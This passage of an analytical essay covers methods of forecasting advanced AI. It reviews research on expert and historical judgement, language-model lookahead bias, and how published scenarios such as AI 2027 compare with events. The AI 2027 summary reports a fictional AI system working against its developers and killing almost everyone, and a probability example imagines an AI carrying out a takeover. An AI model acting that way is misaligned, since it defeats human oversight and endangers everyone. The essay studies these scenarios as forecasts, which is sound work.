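Drug development has a much slower final stage. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) describes a final trial in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the trial's start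 "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026). If other technology moved ten times as fast as usual, it would go through 30 to 40 years' worth of change before the drug reached patients.

The comparison partly reflects the different stages being measured. A mathematical problem counts as solved once there is a proof, but a drug is approved only after people have tested it and a regulator has agreed. Even with the proofs written, Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to work out exactly what OpenAI's agents achieved in more than 700 papers, many over 100 pages long. The new method of multiplying matrices isn't yet practical. AI has sped up discovery in both fields, but understanding, testing and use still take people a long time, as they did in factories that had bought electric motors.

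AI could increase the number of new drugs even if each one still took years to test. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates and companies tested them all at once, patients might wait several years for the first and then get ten times as many each year. The supply of doctors, hospitals and willing patients would then limit the number of trials. Ten trials the size of rentosertib's, all for the same uncommon disease, would need 3,200 patients.

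A scenario for the next decade should therefore give each field and each stage its own speed. By 2030, mathematicians might have centuries' worth of new theorems while regulators are only just deciding whether to approve rentosertib. No decade of the twentieth century had this combination, so a writer can't produce it by replaying the past at ten times the speed.

### How far the defence succeeds

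MacAskill gives the main defence of the exercise in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where he says it is meant to convey how much change people would have to deal with. He says the most important flaw in the analogy is that some fields would move fast while regulation or physical experiments would hold others up. An ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan, for example, would take about 70 years however clever the researchers were. He expects governments to be slower than private companies to rely on AI advice, because of rules on data privacy and purchasing and doubts about handing political power to machines.

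As a stress test, the scenario needs only to describe a possible course of events, which is a good answer to the objection that the next decade won't contain another Cuban crisis. A familiar century also makes the strain easier to imagine than an abstract growth rate would. The defence works less well for the speed of change, because MacAskill and Moorhouse present a century in a decade as likely. That forecast has to rest on their argument about AI research.

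The strain on institutions also depends on which events speed up. Suppose a ministry can settle five major questions a year and normally gets three. If all three come from new technology, a tenfold speed-up brings thirty, and the ministry falls behind by 25 a year. If only one comes from technology and the other two come on a fixed schedule, it gets twelve and falls behind by seven. The ministry is overloaded once technology moves more than about 1.7 times as fast as usual in the first case, and more than three times as fast in the second. The warning about institutions could therefore be right even if progress never came close to a century in a decade, but a planner would need to know how many of the ministry's questions come from technology to estimate when it would be overloaded.

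MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparations that partly avoid the mismatch. Governments could start training civil servants to use AI now, while there is time to learn. They could also agree in advance on rules that take effect when technology reaches a certain point. For instance, limits on claiming resources in space might begin once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Such a rule would take effect on time however fast the technology arrived, provided governments had agreed on it by then.

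## Experiments on historical judgement and on imagined scenarios

Every kind of scenario described so far depends on judgements about history, such as which past case resembles AI, which theory explains it, or which events would speed up. Psychologists and political scientists have tested such judgements since the 1970s, mostly with questions about politics and war. Some of their results apply to AI better than others.

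### Experts with one big theory

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s. The 284 participants, who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, made nearly 30,000 forecasts. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives examples of the questions, such as whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Some questions concerned events up to five years after 1988. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. Many questions offered three outcomes, such as more, less or about the same, so someone who knew nothing could give each a probability of one third.

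Tetlock also measured how the experts thought. Borrowing from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called those who explained the world with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who used whichever ideas seemed to fit foxes. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hedgehogs did no better than random guessing, while the foxes showed modest foresight. Thinking style mattered more for accuracy than an expert's profession or political beliefs.

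Hedgehogs tended to give more extreme probabilities, which can make a forecaster with a partly correct theory score worse than one who knows nothing. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average of

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Suppose a theory picks out events that happen 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster who gives each of them 70 per cent scores 0.21, but one who gives each of them 95 per cent scores 0.27.

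These results are a reason to give less weight to an AI scenario that follows from a single theory, such as accelerating returns or rivalry between states. They are a much weaker reason to trust a scenario because its writer draws on many theories, since the foxes did only modestly better than chance on fairly familiar kinds of political question. Hedgehogs also sometimes predict dramatic changes that foxes miss, and a planner designing a stress test may want those predictions even though many are false alarms.

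In the Good Judgment Project, a later series of tournaments, some amateurs consistently beat experts. These "superforecasters" analysed questions methodically, thought in probabilities and changed their forecasts as news came in. Most questions had an answer within about a year, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Someone writing a scenario today about AI in 2035 won't get such feedback in time to use it.

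In another contest, social scientists forecast how depression, prejudice and political polarisation would change during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their forecasts were no more accurate than those of a sample of ordinary Americans. The more accurate teams had relevant expertise, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on earlier data. This somewhat supports starting from a record like the hospital ministry's, but those teams were forecasting things that researchers already measured, and there are no such statistics for AI takeovers.

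### Knowing how the story ended

Anyone who studies Cortés already knows that he won. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of how likely it was. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff asked all of them to judge from the description alone. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The effect also occurred when the stated outcome was false. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those not told an outcome.

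Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Historians may be prone to a related error, because a good account of why something happened can make it seem inevitable. Gill and colleagues cite Aroop Mukharji and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue in *Bound to Happen* that everyone, including professional historians, plays down uncertainty to some degree when analysing the past. Mukharji and Zeckhauser call this explanation bias.

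Both biases make a past case look like a stronger precedent than it was. A writer who reads that horses, steel and local allies brought down the Aztecs may conclude that an invader with these advantages usually wins, although several failed expeditions had horses and steel too. Writers can guard against this by asking what a well-informed person would have expected when Cortés had just landed and had no allies yet.

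A strong theory can make people even less willing to admit that history might have gone differently. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, asked professional observers of world politics about moments when events nearly took another course. They tended to reject a close call if it undermined their preferred explanation of the past, especially if they liked simple and settled answers. For instance, someone convinced that nuclear deterrence is reliable might deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war. Experts who liked such answers were also the readiest to accept a close call that excused their own failed forecast by suggesting it had almost come true. Writers whose AI scenarios fail could make the same excuse, and it is more credible if they would also accept it from a rival.

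### Imagined alternatives that add up to too much

Imagining other ways the past could have gone is an obvious remedy for hindsight bias, and Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that it can work. Many experts, including some with firm theories, surprised themselves when they thought through a what-if story. But the more effort they put into such stories, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them.

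In one experiment, experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent ending had been at different points in the Cuban missile crisis. The two estimates added up to only slightly more than 100 per cent. The experts also judged six kinds of violent ending separately. Those six estimates added up to much more than the single estimate for violence, so their total with the estimate for a peaceful ending was well above 100 per cent.

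Suppose an expert gives peace a probability of 70 per cent and violence 30. The expert then considers six violent endings separately, including an accidental missile launch, an American invasion of Cuba and a clash over Berlin, and gives each 10 per cent. Violence now has 60 per cent and peace still has 70, so the total is 130. Dividing every figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100, but leaves violence at 46 per cent instead of 30. We can't tell from the arithmetic which figure is better, because the list may have reminded the expert of real dangers or made remote ones vivid.

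Thinking about the future has the same effect. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through scenarios for Canada and Japan and raised their probabilities for many different futures at once. The foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more susceptible, perhaps because they found it easier to take each story seriously.

This is a direct warning to groups that write several AI scenarios and discuss each at length. Before the discussion, members could check that the scenarios don't overlap, then write down a probability for each one and for "none of these", with the total equal to 100 per cent. If the total has grown by the end, they should ask which increases came from new evidence.

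### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding detail to a single scenario can also make it seem more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. But both events can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do.

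People make the conjunction error when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. They may judge an invasion followed by a break in diplomatic relations to be more likely than the break alone, because the invasion supplies a reason for it. Writers of AI scenarios similarly add motives, places and dates, which can make a story more convincing but never more probable.

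Suppose an AI scenario has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely provided that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 per cent. Each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely for the story to have an even chance. A reader who finds every step believable can easily miss how quickly the small doubts multiply. However, the 11 per cent applies only to this exact sequence. The ending may be much more likely, because other sequences could lead to it.

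Multiplying probabilities can also make a story look too unlikely if the writer forgets that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and got about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who survives several stages has shown he is stronger than he first looked. If the probabilities had risen from 50 per cent to 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90, the result would have been about 13 per cent. An AI that had completed the first five steps of a takeover would also have shown abilities that made the sixth more likely.

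Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy for the conjunction error. In a question about heart attacks, 65 per cent of people made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many people out of 100. Planners could imagine 100 possible futures and count how many contain the first event, how many of those also contain the second, and so on.

### Listing several past cases first

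*Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green, 2004) describes a method for making people consider more than the first case that comes to mind. Experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how closely each resembles the new situation, and match each past outcome to one of the possible outcomes now. An administrator then works out the forecast from their answers, which makes it harder for the experts to fit the forecast to their first impression.

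In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested the method by asking experts to predict what the parties would decide in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. Separate work on these kinds of conflict reports forecasting results for students and for role playing, in which students acted out the parties' negotiations.

| Method | Forecasts that were correct |
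|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 29% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |
| Students playing the parties | 62% |

The figures for unaided judgement come from Green and Armstrong (2004). *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice ones. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28 per cent of the 68 high-confidence forecasts were correct, compared with 41 per cent of the 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, the gap could be due to chance, but it gives planners no reason to prefer more confident experts.

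The rise from 32 to 46 per cent is encouraging, although the experts were still wrong more often than right and eight conflicts are a small sample. The 60 per cent came from experts who could recall two similar cases and had lived through one of them, and they may simply have known more about that kind of conflict. Other experts might not do as well if a planner made them list a second case.

A later test also found that structured analogies helped, but by less. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) had people forecast the impact of special events, such as conflicts and epidemics, and structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement. Green and Armstrong's figures amount to a relative improvement of about 44 per cent, but the two studies used different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. As in the earlier work, accuracy improved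 with expertise and with the number and relevance of the analogies.

The method is better suited to predicting a government's decisions than the speed of an AI takeoff. A planner who wants to know how a government would respond to a rival's secret AI project can list possible decisions and find officials who have worked on similar disputes. Role playing might also help, since it did well on the same kind of question. Takeoff speed isn't a decision by identifiable parties, and nobody alive has direct experience of the conquest of Mexico or the electrification of factories. For that question, the method helps mainly because a writer has to compare Cortés with other cases and rate them all before seeing which forecast results.

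### Predictions about the past

Nobody can score a scenario for 2035 today, but the theory of history behind it may imply something about the past that nobody has checked. A retrodiction is a prediction about an unknown part of the past, which people can test when the evidence appears. *Predicting the Past*, by nine historians and social scientists including Tetlock, argues that scholars in these fields already make such predictions, often without realising it. One historian, for example, concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively stopped being an issue in 1940. Documents that came to light later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades.

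Gill and colleagues describe four ways to make or test retrodictions:

- Historians can add specific predictions to an article, with their reasons and how confident they are, and leave others to test them. Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did this in 2000 for Soviet decisions at the end of the Cold War.
- They can publish their predictions before they open the key files or interview witnesses, then check them.
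- They can find predictions in work that others have already published and compare them with new evidence. Anyone can do this, but old claims are often too vague to score and rarely come with a level of confidence.
- Organisers who have seen newly released documents can hold a tournament, giving historians the background and asking them to predict what the documents show. This takes more work but produces enough answers to compare people and methods.

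Some historians may object that history is too unpredictable for this, or that lessons from one case won't transfer to another. Gill and colleagues answer that nobody knows how far this is true until someone runs the tests, and that forecasting research has found some people to be consistently better than others. Historians may also object that they already revise their views when new evidence appears. But they do so rarely, and often without explaining where the earlier reasoning went wrong, so other historians learn little from the mistake. Historians may also fear being wrong in public. Gill and colleagues reply that historians already challenge each other's claims all the time, and that an explicit prediction only makes the claim clearer.

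The evidence may never appear, because wars destroy archives and some people write little down. Gill and colleagues therefore suggest choosing subjects on which new documents are likely to appear, such as British government files that the National Archives will release after twenty years. Even then, the files that governments release may not be typical of those they keep closed.

The case for retrodiction is still mostly untested. Gill and colleagues report no results from any retrodiction tournament, and they say it is unclear whether foxes would beat hedgehogs at predicting the past as they did at predicting the future. The Soviet archives that opened in the 1990s offer plenty of material for testing this. The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that historians would have to throw away an enormous amount of earlier work on the Soviet Union once they had better data. Gill and colleagues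 would rather score the guesses in that work before discarding it, and they suggest scoring Hobsbawm's own guesses too.

Retrodictions could test the parts of an AI scenario that concern people and institutions. For example, someone might believe that states give up dangerous weapons only when they expect to lose little by it. That person could predict what closed cabinet papers will show about a particular decision. In a simpler test, the official in the invented health ministry could write down an estimate, with a range, of how long an eleventh technology took to reach half of all hospitals, and then open the file. Accurate estimates for several technologies would show that the official understands how hospitals adopt technology, though AI might still spread differently.

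### Language models that may have seen the answers

A language model could make thousands of retrodictions in an afternoon, but its training data usually includes the outcomes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, explain that a model that appears to show foresight may therefore be recalling what happened, a problem known as lookahead bias. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research finding that instructing a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably make it reason as if it didn't. A planner therefore learns very little by asking a chatbot whether it would have foreseen the fall of the Aztecs.

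Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date, but later facts can still get in. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931 that knows about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues set their cutoff at 1913 but found a leak about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced it to a publication that began before the cutoff and continued long after it, because their filter could mistake the starting date for the date of a later volume. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports no evidence of leakage in another family of models, none of which correctly predicted any later president or major event. This result checks what the models know but doesn't measure how well they could forecast from history.

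Recent events allow a cleaner test, as long as researchers save the evidence while each question is still open. In *ForecastGym* (2026), forecasts on 60 settled questions had a Brier score of 0.224 when they were based on saved search results. With searches made afterwards and filtered by date, the score improved to 0.137 with one search service and 0.080 with another, but the filters had failed to remove many pages that revealed the answers.

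In the main test, which used saved search results, four models that existed before the questions closed scored between 0.217 and 0.244, where lower is better. A prediction market scored 0.176. Without any search results, all four models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time, so what they had learned in training about how events usually go was not enough by itself. The questions were about the near future, so the results can't show how well models would judge a decade of AI development, but they are a reason not to rely on a model's general knowledge of history for probabilities.

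AI forecasters can also trust a historical pattern too much. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* examines failures by agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The agents were tested on BTF-2, a set of 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). BTF-2's makers collected the accompanying documents while the questions were still open (*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, 2026).

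One question was whether the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between mid-October and the end of 2025. It had done so every two or three months that year, so the agent gave a 95 per cent probability, but no amendment followed. The September package had been a comprehensive overhaul, timed to a deadline in October, and little remained to be done. The agent mentioned this in its notes but gave more weight to the pattern. Another question was whether at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. No mayoral election had reached that figure since 2001, so the agent gave it 25 per cent, but about 2.2 million people voted.

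FutureSearch chose these cases because the agent got them wrong, so they can't show how often the error occurs. Leaked answers can't explain the errors, since an agent that knew the outcome would have got it right. In both cases the agent had the historical record right but missed a change in the conditions that had produced it. In New York, for example, an independent candidate was trying to mobilise voters whom the city's closed primary had excluded.

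## Published AI scenarios compared with events

Writing a full scenario of advanced AI requires making all of these judgements at once, and some published scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a mostly month-by-month story published in April 2025.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. Its systems outdo the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best humans at every mental task by December. Spies and hackers working for the Chinese government steal one of OpenBrain's models for DeepCent, a Chinese rival that stays a few months behind. In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives hears evidence that OpenBrain's newest system is working against its makers. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system, and AI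 kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans stay in control.

### How the authors built the story

AI 2027 starts with the period up to mid-2025. Its authors wrote that period, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on straight-line projections of computing power, improvements in methods and test scores. From 2027, AI does so much of the research in the scenario that they bent the projections upwards, and they warn that this part is much less certain.

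AI 2027 makes little use of history, and nearly all of it is in the later chapters. It compares forecasting superhuman AI to predicting a third world war, except that superhuman AI would be "an even larger departure from past case studies". Its main historical model is the conversion of civilian factories to war production in the Second World War, which it applies to 2028, when AI directs people in building robot factories. Its guess is that this conversion would go about five times as fast. American factories made roughly 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944, so at that speed three years of wartime expansion would take about seven months. The later chapters also rely on disputed long-run figures showing that economic growth has sped up enormously over human history, and in the scenario it speeds up about thirtyfold more within a few years.

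*AI 2027* gives no probability for its story as a whole, although its authors published probability distributions for some of the milestones. They thought the events it describes for 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added a note to correct a common misunderstanding, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

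A forecaster might give an event a 5 per cent chance of happening in 2026 or earlier, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and less in each later year. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the event happens in some other year, and a 60 per cent chance that it happens after 2028. This forecaster would not be surprised if 2027 passed without it.

### The claims for 2025 and 2026

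Most of the outcomes below come from the AI Futures Project, which graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and published an update in August. The first result comes from an outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*.

| Claim | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks | Mid-2025 | 62% on a revised version, in late September |
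| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Its yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | Late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Its rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | Late 2025 | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other |
| AI makes better methods arrive 50% faster | Early 2026 | Behind schedule, by the authors' estimate |
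| The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | Mid-2026 | About 7 months |
| China starts to nationalise its AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Not achieved, in the authors' view |

The claims in AI 2027 that extended a trend were mostly close, with one clear exception. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent, but it rose by 2.5 points. AI 2027 was less accurate about what governments and companies would do. Its authors call the chapter on China, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. They also name public attention to AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise.

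In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release a model with dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic did something similar nine months earlier, in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* treats the two models as counterparts, but the companies' motives differ. OpenBrain mainly wants to use its model for its own research, while Anthropic wanted other organisations to repair their software.

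The late 2026 chapter's claim that "AI has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones" could hardly fail, because it would fit almost any recent year. The chapter also describes a 30 per cent rise in the stock market during 2026 and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington, which are specific enough for anyone to check when the year ends.

The authors also published a curve for the length of coding task that AI could complete. On its central path, by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 120 hours, or about three working weeks. METR's November estimate for the best public models was up to 27 hours, for tasks they complete only half the time. The gap is slightly more than two doublings, so at METR's current pace AI is at least eight months behind the curve. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and the companies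 have stronger unreleased models.

### Turning a score into a date

In February the authors concluded that progress on their measurable claims was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. They use this figure to move the story's dates. If the story began at time t₀ and places an event at time T, and reality moves at a fraction v of its pace, the event should happen at

t₀ + (T − t₀) / v.

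The story began in April 2025, and the authors treat the start of 2027, 1.75 years later, as when AI automates coding. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, that step would take 2.7 years, which puts automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence a year and a half later, in mid-2029. The authors then adjusted for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, which moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

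The August update put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that events had sped up since the earlier estimate, because the update dropped the mid-2025 test scores from the calculation, including the poor SWE-bench result, along with some claims about computing power.

The February figure of 58 to 66 per cent also depended on averaging first within categories such as revenue and computing power. A plain average of the 15 separate claims gave 75 per cent and their median was 84 per cent, because seven of them concerned computing power, where the story was mostly on schedule. The result for coding tasks depended on which curve was used for comparison. In February the measured length of these tasks was growing at 104 per cent of the pace of the central path, but at 66 per cent of the pace of the graph published in April 2025, which contained an error.

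The score in an outside count depends heavily on which claims are included. In April 2026 the tracker listed 53 predictions and judged 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The confirmed predictions alone make up 26 per cent of the total. The tracker's author also counted those ahead of schedule or on track as doing well, which gives 27 of the 53, or 51 per cent. Leaving out the "emerging" and not yet testable predictions raises the share to 27 out of 31, or 87 per cent.

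### How much AI research AI does

The later chapters depend most on the claim that AI will speed up AI research, which is also the hardest claim to assess. Kokotajlo's central estimate in August was that AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. A METR study had found a gain of between 4 and 20 per cent, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own gain at fourfold on average, which may well be too high.

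The authors marked themselves down heavily on this claim, mostly because they now think the scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, as one of them explained in a reply published by Second Thoughts. On that view, part of the shortfall comes from the starting estimate rather than from slow progress since.

Anthropic published a different kind of figure in September 2026. It estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. If the work that Claude led took up no staff time and everything else went on as before, the same staff could do

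1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as much. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true gain in labour could be larger. But research also needs computing power for experiments, which more labour doesn't supply, so progress could speed up by less.

In the story, AI makes methods improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The story attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and half to more computing power, so overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. METR's assessors at Anthropic reported in October that the pace of overall progress had very roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. Even if AI accounted for only half of that increase, it would be making progress at Anthropic 1.5 times as fast, about the same as in the story.

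The 26 per cent is consistent with that but can't confirm it, because Kokotajlo and colleagues never stated what share of research AI would lead. The rise within six months is more informative than the level, because the story describes a similarly rapid handover. If work that AI leads counts as work it has automated, the rise takes Anthropic about halfway to the point at which Sarma and colleagues advised planners to reconsider their longer timelines.

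### The authors' changes of date

When *AI 2027* came out, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that could do all of a leading company's coding. The team's model gave December 2028, but he added time for possible mistakes in it. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding was late 2029, under a slightly easier definition. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it moved earlier, to mid-2028, over the next three months. In August it moved slightly earlier again.

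The August update includes a simple calculation behind such dates. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the authors assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central values were a present u of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a u of 20 when AI can replace the programmers. This takes

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to May 2028. With METR's upper figure of 1.2 as the starting point, it would take 33 months, until May 2029. With the Anthropic staff's figure of 4, it would take 13 months, until September 2027. The disagreement over how much AI helps today is therefore enough to move the forecast by 20 months.

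The authors found it encouraging that two other methods, one based on the length of coding tasks and one on company revenue, gave similar dates. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple calculation before he set some of his inputs.

Forecasts made since August will be harder to check, because the authors now predict what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a government intervention slowed progress, that would not count against the forecasts, and anyone checking them would have to judge how fast AI would have advanced without the intervention. Forecasting this way makes sense for people who are trying to bring about such a slowdown. The authors published proposals for regulating American AI companies in August,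 and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true when writing the history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He gave the story no overall probability and relied on trends in AI much more than on historical cases. The period it covers is now almost over.

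| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI works through problems step by step in words | Yes |
| Developers get better answers by using more computing power for each one | Yes |
| The United States restricts exports of AI chips | Yes, from October 2022 |
| Training a single model costs $100 million or more | Yes, with GPT-4 |
| AI matches expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Meta's Cicero played at a high level in 2022 |
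| AI assistants come into their own in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people used them earlier |
| AI propaganda and censorship help to split the internet into ideological territories | Not on the scale he described |

That makes four hits, two developments that came sooner than he expected, and one miss. The four hits are the ones the *AI 2027* team chose to mention, so the proportion means little. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a fairer impression in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, where he compares the essay to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The record is still impressive, since few people in 2021 expected any of this.

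Both of Kokotajlo's scenarios were more accurate about technology than about society. The 2021 essay predicted slower progress on Diplomacy and assistants than occurred, while *AI 2027* has so far been somewhat too fast. In both, he expected people and governments to react more dramatically than they did. Second Thoughts quotes one of the authors acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

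### Five futures without a favourite

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built its five scenarios of July 2025 by combining different assumptions about AI and the world. It then revised them with its own staff and outside experts, and sought informal comments from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

A simple version of this method has three parameters: how fast AI improves, how far governments cooperate, and how many companies control the best systems. With three settings for each, there are 27 combinations. The writers discard inconsistent combinations and develop a few that differ widely. History could help them decide which combinations are believable, but CFG considers AI so new that historical analogies are of limited use.

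In one of the futures in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI fails to transform the economy as quickly as its developers promised, and private investors stop funding huge new training centres. The scenario's account of mid-2025 to early 2026 was partly right, since developers did keep releasing better reasoning models that excelled at coding and mathematics. But investors had not stopped funding AI by August 2026, when Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's update, expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had expected in December.

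This doesn't count against CFG, because at most one of five alternatives can happen as written. CFG presents them as possibilities, without ranking them by probability. If it had given this one a 20 per cent chance, the Brier penalty for its failure would be only 0.04, compared with 0.49 at 70 per cent. Without probabilities, a reader can check only whether events stay within the range of the five scenarios, which is more likely the more widely they differ. The set can still be used for stress tests, but a ministry that wants to divide a budget among the five has to supply the probabilities itself.

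### Working backwards with history

RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, gave the past a much larger role in a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop, which used backcasting, in which people imagine already living in a future they want and work out how society got there.

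The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The organisers gave them two pleasant versions of 2045. In "Rising Choir", AI supports local production and direct democracy, from villages to international bodies. In "The Singularis", people who have enhanced themselves with AI live in harmony with people who have not. Participants had to explain which actions between 2025 and 2030 had made such a future possible, what followed, and which surprises had helped or hindered it.

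They also received three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The first covered machines that displaced workers, including the decades when British output grew faster than wages. The second covered the effects of electricity and similar technologies on productivity and growth. The third covered the American monopolies of the period and the government's response to them.

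The participants produced policy ideas but no dated predictions or probabilities. They discussed the risk of monopoly in AI, more flexible regulation with closer cooperation between government and industry, and international agreements to keep rules and markets from fragmenting. The concern about monopoly matches one of the case studies, but people who work on AI policy often raise it without having read about nineteenth-century trusts.

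The organisers believe the history widened the participants' imagination and made the discussion more realistic. But they had no comparison group, and most participants already had ties to RAND or the institute. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops include a wider range of people, let participants write their own scenarios, and formally test whether the history helps. One way would be to give the case studies to half the groups and ask independent judges to rate the resulting plans without knowing which groups had them.

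### What a good or bad score supports

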